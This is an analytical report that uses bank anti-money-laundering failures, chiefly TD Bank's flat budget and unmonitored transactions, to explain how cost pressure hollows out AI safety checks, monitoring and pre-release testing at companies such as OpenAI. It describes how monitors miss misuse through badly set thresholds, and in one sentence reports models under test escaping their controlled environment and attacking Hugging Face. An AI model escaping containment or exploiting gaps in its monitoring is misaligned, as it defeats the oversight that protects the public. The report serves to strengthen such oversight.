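# How Cost Pressure Weakens the Safety Checks on AI Systems: Lessons from Bank Compliance Failures

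## The checks on an AI system and the bank record they are compared with

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems check whether the systems are safe and whether anyone is misusing them. The developer, which builds the underlying model, tests it before release. The deployer, which uses the model in a product or an organisation, may test it again in that setting. Once people are using the system, software monitors its inputs and outputs, and staff review whatever the software flags. Any such check, whether a test, a monitor, a review or an audit, is a verification step.

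Checks cost money and time, and a company can save both without abolishing any of them. It can cut the testers' time from three weeks to three days, or keep the monitoring software running but halve the team that reads its output. If the cuts go far enough, they leave a hollowed-out check, which still formally exists but no longer finds what the company set it up to find.

AI companies publish test results for their models but little about staffing, unread alerts or postponed repairs, so outsiders can rarely see a safety check weaken. The public record on banks is much fuller. US law requires them to monitor customers' payments for criminal money, and several let this monitoring weaken while keeping the formal procedures in place. When the authorities caught them, prosecutors put internal memos, budgets and chat messages into public court filings. HSBC settled such a case in 2012, U.S. Bancorp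 in 2018 and TD Bank in 2024.

### How a bank looks for criminal money

Criminals launder money by moving it through accounts and businesses to hide its origin. A bank's anti-money-laundering (AML) programme is the set of controls it must use to detect and report suspected criminal money. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 is the basis for this duty, and banks send the reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

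A bank's compliance work begins when a customer opens an account. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require the bank to obtain a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth. The bank then verifies the customer's identity and checks the customer against government lists of known or suspected terrorists. It must also understand what the customer wants the account for and use that to build a risk profile.

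The profile matters later, when the bank monitors the account. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) writes the manual that US bank examiners use, and FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* gives the example of a cheque-cashing business, which should withdraw cash to pay its customers. Large cash deposits would be odd even if the business had always made them, but software that compares the account only with its own past would then miss them.

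In a large bank, monitoring software checks transactions against scenarios, which are rules that each describe one suspicious pattern. When activity fits a scenario, the software raises an alert so that someone can look more closely. In *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), Department of Justice prosecutors described this system and said that a bank of that size cannot meet its legal duties without it.

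Most scenarios contain a threshold, the score or amount above which a case becomes an alert, and a badly placed threshold can make a scenario miss what it is meant to catch. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, so people with cash to hide often split it into deposits slightly below that. As FFIEC points out, a scenario that reacts only to more than $10,000 in a day will miss these deposits. In below-threshold testing, staff review a sample of cases just under the threshold, and if many are suspicious, the threshold is too high. This testing can't detect suspicious payments that never enter the software, so a bank also has to know the coverage of its monitoring, meaning the share of all activity that it checks.

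Analysts review the alerts and either close them or pass them on for investigation. Alerts that nobody has yet reviewed form the backlog. A bank with too few analysts may be tempted to make the software less sensitive so that it raises only as many alerts as the staff can handle. The FFIEC instructs examiners to check that a bank does not set the volume of alerts solely to match its staffing.

If the suspicion holds up, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN. It must generally do so when at least $5,000 is involved, or at any amount if an insider has committed the crime. FFIEC accepts that a bank cannot in practice catch everything, and has examiners judge mainly the bank's procedures. They also look at individual filing decisions to see whether the procedures work.

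Someone independent must then test the whole programme. That test is one of the five parts that US law requires at a minimum:

1. internal controls that keep the bank in compliance;
2. independent testing, by the bank's own personnel or by an outside party;
3. one or more named people who answer for day-to-day compliance;
4. training for the staff concerned;
5. customer due diligence according to risk, including the ongoing monitoring that leads to SARs.

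The fifth part dates from 2016, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026), and FinCEN may soon merge it into the first. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises an April 2026 proposal that would leave banks with four parts and the same due diligence duties. The federal banking agencies are preparing matching rules, which *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, still listed as proposals in late October.

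The April proposal also distinguishes between establishing a programme, which means designing it, and maintaining it, which means carrying it out in practice. Hollowing-out is mostly a failure to maintain. Prosecutors wrote, for example, that TD Bank's programme had elements that "appeared adequate on paper".

Government examiners supervise all of this and can demand a bank's files. After a serious failure, the authorities can also appoint a compliance monitor, an outside person or firm that checks that the bank fixes its controls. Or they can impose an asset cap, which bars the bank from growing beyond a set size until the fixes are complete.

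### The same steps for an AI system

Developers first check the model itself. Testers run it through fixed sets of tasks to measure, for example, how much it helps with a cyberattack or how often it gives dangerous medical advice. Fixed tasks find only the failures that someone thought of in advance, so developers add red-teaming, in which people or other AI models try to make the system fail or do harm.

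The results inform the release decision, in which the developer formally approves a model for use and sets the conditions it must meet first. The developer might release the model to a small group of customers first, or hold back a feature until a safeguard is ready. Deployers make a similar decision with less information, because they have only the developer's published results and their own trials.

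After release, the checks look much more like a bank's. Software scores requests and answers. For AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, it also scores the actions they take. Cases that score above a threshold become alerts. Human reviewers read some of these alerts and can block a user, tighten a safeguard or report the fault to the people who train the model. There is no general equivalent of a bank's suspicious activity report (SAR), and in most cases the company decides for itself whether to tell the authorities.

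The last checks come from outside the developer, though some take place before release. Developers give independent evaluators access to a model or commission an audit. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported a lack of trust in such groups because some have close ties to the industry and they share investors and funders with it.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) expect staged release and safety testing to reduce accidents significantly if companies apply them rigorously. They also warn of "safety washing", in which a company advertises its commitments while cutting corners on tests or skipping outside red-teaming. This resembles a bank compliance programme that looks adequate on paper.

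Side by side, the two chains look like this:

| Step | Bank | AI system | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Identify the customer, build a risk profile | Test and red-team the model | The bank examines its customers, the developer its own product |
| Permission | Open the account | Release decision | An account admits one customer; a release can reach millions of users |
| In use | Scenarios raise alerts on payments | Software raises alerts on requests, answers and actions | The law obliges banks to monitor |
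| Human review | Analysts close alerts or pass them on | Reviewers block users or report faults | Little: a backlog can build up in both |
| Reporting | SAR to FinCEN | Mostly at the company's discretion | No general duty for AI companies |
| Independent check | Independent testing, government examiners | Outside evaluators, auditors | Examiners have a right to the files; evaluators mostly need an invitation |

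Bank checks most resemble AI checks in monitoring and human review, and the bank evidence is most relevant there. The resemblance is weakest at the first stage, because checking a customer's identity has little in common with testing a model. The closest banking equivalent to a model test is probably the testing of monitoring software.

### Why companies cut checks first

A company's accounts record the cost of a check every quarter, but not the harm it prevents. Suppose that a review team costs $10 million a year and that, without it, the company would run a one-in-twenty risk each year of a failure costing $400 million. The team is worth keeping, because it removes an expected loss of $20 million a year. But an executive who dissolves it has a good chance of never regretting the decision, since the probability of five years without a failure is about 77% (0.95 to the fifth power). In that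 case the accounts show $50 million saved and nothing lost, and the executive has probably moved to another job.

A low number of alerts does not show whether monitoring software works, because the software may be broken or there may have been little to detect that year. A manager who wants to believe that the risk has gone down can cite a fall in alerts as evidence.

Much of the harm also falls on other people. The victims of a drug gang are seldom customers of the bank that moves its money. Congress recognised this when it told regulators to consider that banks are, in the words of FinCEN's summary, "spending private compliance funds for public and private benefit". A developer that pays reviewers to look for fraudsters among its users is also spending its own money partly for the public's benefit.

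All this explains why checks are an easy target. The push to cut them comes from at least three pressures, which damage different things.

A fixed budget gradually weakens checks as activity grows, even if nobody decides to weaken them. TD Bank's managers called theirs a "flat cost paradigm". If activity grows by 20% a year and the budget for checks stays level, the money for each transaction falls by more than half in four years. The backlog grows, staff postpone updates until the next year, and someone eventually proposes a higher threshold.

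A deadline set by rivals quickly cuts into the testing done between finishing a model and launching it. Grey and Segerie describe how one company shortens its safety testing to release sooner, which improves its own prospects and worsens those of its competitors, so they shorten theirs to keep up. All of them end up in roughly the same relative positions as before, but investing less in safety than they would have liked. Mills adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, which were preparing in September 2026 to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, also faced pressure from investors to justify those valuations with ever better models. More money for testing may not help, because some tests take weeks however many people work on them. The bank record is also a weaker guide to this pressure, since banks monitor accounts continuously and have no single launch date to meet.

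Friction for customers can weaken a check even when the check has all the money and time it needs. Questions at the counter and blocked payments annoy customers, usually honest ones. Prosecutors accused TD Bank's executives of putting the "customer experience" ahead of compliance. An AI product can cause similar annoyance by refusing a nurse's question about overdoses or suspending the nurse's account. Some of these complaints deserve consideration, because a check that stops many honest people and few criminals is a bad check. Congress also wants banks to serve more people who now lack accounts while keeping criminals out. But if a company adjusts a check's threshold only in response to complaints, the check will only get looser, because the people harmed by missed cases do not know there was anything to complain about.

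### How far the comparison holds

The two industries differ most in what the law requires of them. Banks must monitor transactions, and examiners can ask for the evidence. According to the statement of facts in U.S. Bancorp's settlement with the Department of Justice, an employee left the real reason for ending a test out of the minutes, partly because examiners could request them. Most AI companies have no such duty and no examiners. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to test them and report serious incidents. But for most AI applications, Grey and Segerie found approval processes "minimal or nonexistent", and they considered liability law underdeveloped.

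Legal requirements produce some checks that nobody in the company wanted, and those are the easiest to weaken, whereas a developer that built a monitor by choice presumably had a use for it. So although bank checks decayed even when the law required them, AI checks will not necessarily decay faster. Legal requirements have not made American banking a model of success either. Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, reported in December that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards on money laundering, and two other international bodies had found the United States falling short.

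The bank record is also biased, because it includes only banks that the authorities caught. It leaves out banks that cut their controls without harm, as well as banks that severely weakened them and escaped notice. Nobody can tell from it how often cost-cutting ruins a check, or how many savings were harmless.

The banks also negotiated these facts with prosecutors. U.S. Bancorp and the prosecutors stipulated that their statement was true and accurate, and TD Bank waived indictment and pleaded guilty. A bank has every reason to dispute a falsehood before it signs, so the individual facts are probably dependable. The selection of facts is less dependable, because prosecutors had to show wilful failure. That favours memos in which somebody knew of a problem and did nothing, and confusion or bad software may have played a larger part than the filings suggest. The filings are still good evidence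 of how checks decay, since they record who asked for more staff, what answer came back, and which test stopped and when, but they are no evidence of how often this happens.

AI companies have one clear advantage over the banks in these cases, because a model can read every conversation for a fraction of what a human reader would cost. Coverage therefore need not shrink when the budget is flat. But U.S. Bancorp had monitoring software too, with too few people to investigate the alerts, and cheaper detection can make that kind of shortage worse. If a second model does the reviewing, someone still has to check whether its judgements are sound, just as FFIEC expects banks to have their monitoring software independently validated. Mills also expects the number of partly autonomous agents to make live review extremely difficult. Banks may eventually catch up, since FinCEN proposes to give them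 credit for effective AI tools when it considers enforcement.

Competition can raise safety as well as lower it. Drug makers compete hard but rarely cut corners on safety. Grey and Segerie attribute this to regulators who can refuse a drug, heavy liability, and doctors and patients who prefer medicines with a proven record. AI customers pay for reliability too. According to Mills, some of them regard models with openly available weights as the safer choice, and President Trump is among those who point to liability as a check on careless companies. But Grey and Segerie doubt that buyers can judge AI safety well enough to reward it.

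Whether customers push a developer to keep its checks strong probably depends on who gets hurt. A shop whose chatbot invents refund terms will hear about it within days and can change supplier. If a stranger uses the same model to plan a fraud, the victim buys nothing from the developer and so can't take their business elsewhere. Some customers prefer weak checks. The launderer who moved about $470 million through TD Bank had tried many institutions, and said he took most of his money there because its rules were by far the most permissive.

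## Setting the budget for checks

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, kept its spending on anti-money-laundering controls roughly level for years while its business grew. Under its "flat cost paradigm", every department had to operate each year on the previous year's budget. The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 as part of a $1.8 billion settlement, and the filings describe how the budget rule affected its checks.

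### Ten years of level spending

A global AML group at the bank's Canadian parent set the American bank's AML budget. According to the Department of Justice, the group spent less on the American bank's AML programme in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, while that bank's profits rose by about 26%. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds that TD knowingly spent "an order of magnitude less than its peers", or roughly a tenth as much. That comparison is less certain than the prosecutors' figures, because TD admitted the facts in its guilty plea but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's order.

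Senior executives set the budget rule. In their annual self-assessments, the global head of AML and the officer responsible for the American programme both listed keeping to it as an accomplishment, writing that they had developed the programme within the flat budget "without compromising risk appetite". A manager who expects credit for staying within a budget has little reason to report that it is too small, and FinCEN found that AML managers were slow to pass requests for more resources upwards. The global head did write to a senior executive in 2019 about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the American budget stayed essentially flat.

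Executives applied the rule in ordinary planning meetings. In August 2019 several AML executives met to discuss the next year's budget and listed monitoring projects they could push into future years. They postponed two projects that the bank never completed. They put off one for building new scenarios because "new scenario development means new data and a lot of work effort", and another on manual monitoring because nobody had the capacity to do it.

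Some of the savings led to higher costs later. In late 2016 TD began upgrading its monitoring software, expecting to finish by October 2017. The project ran short of staff and funds, and the bank turned down a request for more computer memory because of the cost. The upgrade took until December 2019. By then the bank was spending more on staff to keep the backlog of alerts from growing, and software failures had caused part of that backlog.

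TD also froze all changes to its scenarios during the upgrade. Soon afterwards it decided to replace the software, and it froze changes again. It only began using the replacement in August 2024. So for most of eight years, managers could answer any request for a new scenario by saying that a better system was coming.

### What the software did not check

The Department of Justice found that TD added no scenarios from at least 2014 to late 2022 and removed at least nine. FinCEN's dates differ slightly, because it counts a dozen new scenarios between 2013 and 2015. But it also found that between 2017 and 2021 staff proposed six more and the bank introduced none of them.

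The old scenarios applied the same dollar thresholds to a one-person business as to a Fortune 500 company, and none of them detected changes in a customer's usual behaviour. In 2015 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks, told TD to monitor its high-risk customers more closely. Executives put the project on hold in 2016 for lack of resources and again in 2017, partly because of cost. The bank told the OCC in three successive annual examinations that the new scenarios were in development, but it never introduced them.

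When TD did change a scenario, it almost always did so to reduce the number of alerts. After 2013, executives removed countries from its list for closer monitoring but added none. They approved only changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives" (alerts about innocent activity). One review found that adding every country the bank considered high-risk would raise monthly alerts by more than 250%.

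The largest gap was in coverage. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the software left 14.6 billion transactions worth more than $18.3 trillion unchecked, which was 92% of the bank's transactions by number and 74% by value. The software skipped most cheques, transfers between accounts at TD, and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that carries wages, benefits and household bills.

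The total makes the failure look somewhat worse than it was, because much of this money was harmless. Prosecutors call it a mix of lower-risk and higher-risk activity, and a bank can reasonably monitor salaries less closely than cash. But TD had no analysis to support the exclusions and had not systematically reviewed them since 2008. When a regulator noticed the ACH gap, the bank replied that it had historically rated these payments as low risk, but then could not find any document showing this. Its coverage assessments had listed ACH payments as monitored, but this was true only of the small international portion, and nobody had tested the claim.

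TD created the gap between 2008 and about 2011, when it limited what the software screened. That was before most of the budget decisions in the filings, but the flat budget of later years made the gap very hard to close. Software can screen an extra billion payments fairly cheaply, but people have to read the resulting alerts. When TD compared its old system with the replacement in 2023, it estimated that it would need almost three times as many AML staff to handle the projected alerts. A manager with a level budget can't approve wider coverage on those terms, even when it is sensible. An AI company that extends its monitoring to a new product will face the same problem if it pays for the software but not for the reviewers.

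### A rule that almost nothing could trigger

In April 2017, TD began offering individual customers Zelle, a service for sending money to other people's bank accounts by phone. By 2023, they had made about 300 million Zelle transactions worth more than $75 billion. AML staff had pointed out the laundering risks before the launch, but the bank took about three years to create the codes that let its software tell Zelle payments from other debit-card transactions.

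In August 2020 TD added Zelle to two existing scenarios instead of writing a new one. It had designed both for wire transfers, which are usually larger and less frequent. According to the Department of Justice, the scenarios raised an alert when a personal account had more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days. A customer could move at most $2,500 a day through Zelle, and at most $10,000 in any 30 days.

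A customer who sends the daily maximum uses up the month's $10,000 allowance in four days. Zelle payments alone can therefore never exceed the deposit limit, and in FinCEN's version of the rule they can only just reach it. They can reach the $9,000 limit only if the customer sends nine-tenths of the month's allowance within five days. A criminal could instead send $1,600 every five days, which adds up to $9,600 a month, or about $115,000 a year, and no five-day total would reach a fifth of the amount that raises an alert.

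The average Zelle payment at TD was about $250, so a customer would have to make 36 payments of that size in five days to reach $9,000. Prosecutors concluded that the scenarios covered activity that "effectively could not occur through Zelle". The bank expected the scenarios to produce fewer than ten alerts a month.

In May 2021 an analyst was investigating possible human trafficking, which an employee had noticed and reported by hand. Many of the accounts had used Zelle and similar services, but the software had raised no alert on them. Two months later, AML executives told the OCC that the bank had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. Because a statement like this can be literally true, an examiner needs to know a rule's threshold as well as whether the rule exists.

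TD staff asked for a proper Zelle scenario in October 2020. In late 2021 managers put it on hold, saying that new scenarios in the old system were "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required. TD introduced the scenario in February 2023, almost six years after launching Zelle.

The same mistake is easy to make with an AI system. Suppose a monitor flags any user who sends more than 5,000 requests in an hour, but the product cuts users off at 3,000. The monitor will run without error and never flag anyone. Whoever approves a check can guard against this by asking for a realistic example of misuse that would trigger it.

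### What the boards heard

The boards of the bank and its parent companies received warnings. In 2018 TD's internal auditors reported that its scenarios relied on an outdated list of high-risk countries. In 2020 they found that many scenario reviews had been outstanding since 2017, that staff had not made the previous year's changes, and that the bank had no procedure for introducing new scenarios. The OCC had raised that last problem seven years earlier. All the 2020 findings were still open a year later. Nicole Argentieri, the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said in *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks* that consultants and employees had also warned the bank.

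How much the directors understood is less clear. They received the auditors' findings together with plans to fix the problems. Managers also told the American parent company's board that staffing was inadequate and the software upgrade was late, but their forecasts of when the backlog would clear were too optimistic. FinCEN found no evidence that anyone told the boards about the dormant scenarios or the poor testing until late in the period, so a director who read every audit summary might still not have known that the software skipped nine in ten payments.

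A board that sets a budget needs to know how much activity goes unchecked and what checking it would cost. TD's directors mostly received lists of overdue tasks, each with a new completion date.

### The arithmetic of a flat budget

Suppose a company has just enough money to check all its activity today. If activity grows by 15% a year while the budget and the cost of each check stay the same, after five years the company will have about twice as much activity (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01) and will be able to check about half of it.

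Coverage falls gradually, to 87% after one year, then 76%, 66% and 57%. Each year the company loses about 13% of the previous year's coverage, which a manager can plausibly call a manageable gap. But closing the whole gap takes a 15% budget increase after one year, and a doubling of the budget after five. TD eventually had to make that kind of correction, and nearly doubled its AML staff in the six months to May 2024.

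The result depends heavily on the cost of each check:

| Yearly change in the cost of a check | Share of activity checked after five years |
|---|---|
| Rises by 3%, for example through wages | 43% |
| Stays the same | 50% |
| Falls by 5% | 64% |
| Falls by 13% | 100% |

So a flat budget does no harm if the company gets that much more efficient every year. Automated monitoring of an AI system may gain efficiency at that rate for some time, as models become cheaper to run, but human review probably will not.

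The right budget also depends on the purpose of the check. If a developer reads conversations only to estimate how often its model gives dangerous medical advice, a random sample of 10,000 is about as informative for ten million conversations as for one million, so the budget doesn't need to grow with usage. But if the developer wants to catch each user who is planning a fraud, it can miss somebody in any conversation it doesn't check, and it is likely to miss more of these users as the share of conversations it checks falls.

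### Fixed budgets and the alternatives

A company can fix the budget for checks in advance, tie it to the volume of activity, or tie it to risk. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year checking its writing assistant's ten million sessions, or ten cents a session. The next year, the assistant grows to 11.5 million sessions, and the company launches an AI agent that can make payments for customers and handles 200,000 sessions. The company judges that each agent session needs $2 of checking, because a mistake or fraud there costs much more.

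| Budget | Total in the second year | Amount for the new agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $1.00 million | Whatever managers take from the assistant | Coverage shrinks as activity grows |
| Tied to volume | $1.17 million | $20,000 | A small, dangerous product gets very little |
| Tied to risk | $1.55 million | $400,000 | Someone has to rate the risk honestly |

A fixed budget is simple and gives managers a reason to look for waste. There was waste at TD, where a consultant said in 2019 that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff could not concentrate on high-risk customers. But a fixed budget gives managers just as strong a reason to remove useful alerts, and TD's scenario changes suggest that the bank made little effort to distinguish useful alerts from wasteful ones.

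Tying the budget to volume prevents the slow decline calculated above. It would not have helped much when Zelle launched, because the service's volume was presumably still small. The choice of which volume to count also matters. If TD had tied its budget to the transactions that its software monitored, the programme would have looked fully funded even though 92% of transactions went unmonitored.

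A budget tied to risk puts money where the harm is likely to be, and US law already requires banks to base their AML programmes on risk. But managers under pressure can save money by changing the rating. According to FinCEN, TD lowered its risk rating for ACH products to medium in 2018 without recording a reason. In 2019 its staff found 1.6 million customers whom the bank had never rated. A small sample suggested that more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk. A committee of executives recommended against dealing with them, partly because the work would compete with other projects for resources. A risk-based budget would have set aside nothing extra for those customers, because they had no risk rating.

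The TD filings are strong evidence against fixed budgets for a growing business, but they don't show how the alternatives would have performed. A sensible budget would probably combine them, with a minimum that rises with volume and an additional amount for risk. The people who rate the risk should not report to whoever has to fund the checks. A new product's budget should also cover its checks, including reviewers, before it launches. After Zelle launched in 2017, its monitoring had to compete for money with everything else the AML group wanted to do.

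### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Compute, meaning time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models, is often the scarce resource in AI research. In July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set up a team called Superalignment to study how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It made an unusually specific promise to give this work 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

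OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received anything close to 20%. The team got its compute from the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra capacity between reviews, executives routinely refused. Some sources blamed the shortage on the team's loss of influence after Ilya Sutskever, who led it with Jan Leike, voted to dismiss the chief executive in November 2023. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

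All six spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which confirms a shortage but not what percentage the team received. One source said that nobody had ever defined how to calculate the percentage. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team, although doing so made the promise almost impossible to keep.

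Even if OpenAI had honored the pledge as written, safety research would have received a shrinking share of the company's compute as its capacity grew. The pledge was for a fixed amount, 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, rather than a share of future capacity. If capacity had doubled every year after that, this amount would have been only 2.5% of the total three years later.

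Superalignment did research rather than product checks, so its fate does not show that OpenAI's testing got worse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by calling for "rigorous testing" and a close feedback loop. Kahn read this as a shift from theoretical work on future systems to tests of models under development, so some resources may have moved from one kind of safety work to another. The main lesson for anyone who wants to hold a company to such a promise is that the wording matters. A pledge of "at least 5% of all chip-hours in each quarter, with the figure reported to the board" would be smaller, but an auditor could check it.

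### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team checked whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks, for example in biology or cybersecurity, and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to Constantin's summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost their job.

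OpenAI rejected this account. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin. The spokesperson added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI replied.

Despite their different wording, both sides say that different people lead the work on different risks. They disagree about whether those people still form a team, which matters mainly for risks that span subjects, such as an AI agent that breaks into a laboratory's computers to obtain biological data. Constantin thought that no single team now had a full view of the risks, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does.

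There is a reasonable case for the new arrangement. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Brockman as saying that it would bring "deeper integration" of research, safety and security with model development. Testers who work beside the developers can find a fault while it is still cheap to fix. But they may also end up reporting to people with a launch date to meet. OpenAI had already moved in this direction in July, when it merged safety and research under a new vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

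The timing made observers more suspicious. OpenAI had recently disclosed that models under test had escaped their controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Several senior people had also left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). People change jobs for many reasons, so these departures don't prove that a check has weakened. But they leave the company with fewer people who remember why it introduced a particular test and would object if someone dropped it.

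The published facts don't show whether the reorganisation weakened or strengthened the checks, and spending figures would help to settle this. The statement to Constantin named who leads the work but gave no budget, headcount or number of tests. Calcalist puts OpenAI's annualised revenue in August 2026 at about $40 billion, more than 66% higher than at the end of 2025, but gives no figure for safety spending. If use of the models grew as fast as revenue and the safety budget stayed level, safety spending per unit of use fell by about 40% in eight months. If the budget grew faster than revenue, the reorganisation may have made the checks stronger.

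### Telling a saving from a loss

Companies often have good reasons to spend less on a check. Two teams may be doing the same work, a rule may be obsolete, or better software may do in an hour what used to take a week. If companies treated every cut as a loss of safety, they would keep useless checks and have less money for good ones.

A practical test is whether the check still finds as much as it did before. The comparison has to use the same cases for the old version and the new one, since otherwise a fall in findings might only mean that there was less to find. Suppose that a monitor raises 1,000 alerts a month, that 50 of them are real cases of misuse, and that a manager wants to cut the number of alerts to 400:

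| Version | Alerts a month | Real cases found | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Well-designed cut | 400 | 48 | 12% |
| Badly designed cut | 400 | 30 | 7.5% |

Both cuts save 60% of the reviewing work. The first loses two real cases a month, which may be acceptable, but the second loses 20. The share of alerts that turn out to be real goes up in both, so a manager who looks only at that figure will mistake the second cut for an improvement.

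TD made this mistake. When it adjusted its scenarios, it looked mainly at the share of alerts that led to a suspicious activity report and at how to reduce false positives. A 2017 review of the system recommended that TD also pay attention to catching real cases, yet TD had effectively stopped below-threshold testing by the beginning of 2018. Its executives soon learned that another bank had just been penalised for the same thing, but from 2018 to 2022 TD tested the thresholds of only one scenario out of about 40.

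In 2011 TD switched off several scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them and switch them on again, but they stayed off until late 2022. During that time a group that claimed to trade in gold, diamonds and jewellery deposited more than $122 million in cash in one account, and the software raised no alert on it. The Department of Justice later calculated that one of these scenarios alone would have raised about 161 alerts on that account in 13 months. It would have raised another 271 on business accounts belonging to the network of the launderer who favoured TD for its permissive rules.

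Those figures show that switching off the scenario weakened TD's protection, but not how much the scenario would have cost to run. Prosecutors counted only the alerts on known criminals, and the scenario would also have flagged honest shops and restaurants. TD could have estimated both the lost protection and the cost in any year by running the old scenario on recent transactions and having analysts review a sample of the alerts. An AI company can do the same by running a retired monitor on past conversations, if it has kept both.

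The test compares a check with its own past, so a check that was always poor will pass. TD's software missed ACH payments in both 2012 and 2022, and comparing the two years would have shown no decline. The test also doesn't cover new kinds of activity. A monitor can find everything it used to find while customers move to a service it doesn't cover, as they did with Zelle. The company therefore has to add test cases as its products grow.

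OpenAI could apply the test to its reorganised safety work by giving staff an older model whose dangers the Preparedness team had documented, without showing them those results. If the staff found the same dangers in about the same time, including any that spanned more than one subject, that would be good evidence for Brockman's argument.

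## Testing a model before release

A developer does most of its safety testing in the last weeks before a launch, while the rest of the company waits for the model. Companies that cut back on these tests therefore tend to give them less time as well as less money. Banks have no such launch dates, so the evidence in this section comes mostly from AI companies and the outsiders who test for them.

### Six steps and how to trim them

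The developer first chooses which harms to test for. It then runs automated tests, has people attack the model, and lets outside testers run their own tests. Because the model keeps changing during testing, the developer should repeat the important tests on the final version. Finally, it publishes a system card, also called a model card, which describes the tests and their results.

| Step | Main cost | Easy way to trim it | Trace of the cut |
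|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the harms | A few experts' time | Leave one out | A topic missing from the system card |
| Automated tests | Computing power, writing new tests | Reuse old tests, run fewer trials | Every model scores near 100%; few trials, or no number given |
| Red-teaming | Skilled people's hours | Fewer hours, easier attacks | No hours or methods in the card |
| Outside testers | Staff time, delay, risk to secrets | Shorter access, usage caps | Start and end dates, testers' complaints |
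| Repeat on the final version | Delay | Carry over earlier results | The word "checkpoint" or "snapshot" beside a result |
| Publish | Staff time, bad publicity | Publish late, briefly or not at all | The document's date and length |

Choosing which harms to test for is the least expensive step, but a mistake there is serious because the later steps are unlikely to find a harm that nobody is looking for. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, discloses that the company did not test whether Grok 4 could help with radiological or nuclear weapons. xAI reasoned that governments restrict the information and that the materials are hard to get. Because it disclosed the omission, readers can dispute that reasoning.

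Automated tests are cheap to run once they exist. xAI put thousands of harmful requests to Grok 4 in six languages and had another model grade the answers. But new tests can be very expensive to create. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, he said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), partly because the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for it. Buying 40 of these flaws, the number of tasks in the hacking test xAI used, would cost $2 million to $4 million.

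Old tests cost less but lose their value once every model passes them, so dropping them at that point is a real saving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company retired two tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a file or web page to hijack an AI agent, because recent models almost always passed. OpenAI also tested the model against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. Half of these came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in training, so the model could not pass just by having learned to resist that program's attacks.

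OpenAI asks outsiders to test for particular dangers, review its methods, and try the model on tasks from their professions. Outside researchers told Axios that they often had to share one connection with other testers and soon reached its usage cap. A team given two weeks of access may therefore complete only a few days' worth of tests.

### From six months to a few days

Testers had up to six months with GPT-4 before OpenAI launched it in March 2023. According to Windows Central, a person familiar with the work said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the tests.

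In spring 2024, OpenAI had its first big chance to apply a new procedure for testing catastrophic risks, on its GPT-4o model. Three people familiar with the matter told the *Washington Post* (July 2024, reprinted in the *Sun Journal*) that safety staff had felt pressed to hurry the tests to meet a May launch date. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The staff did the tests in one week, and OpenAI sent invitations to the launch party before testing began.

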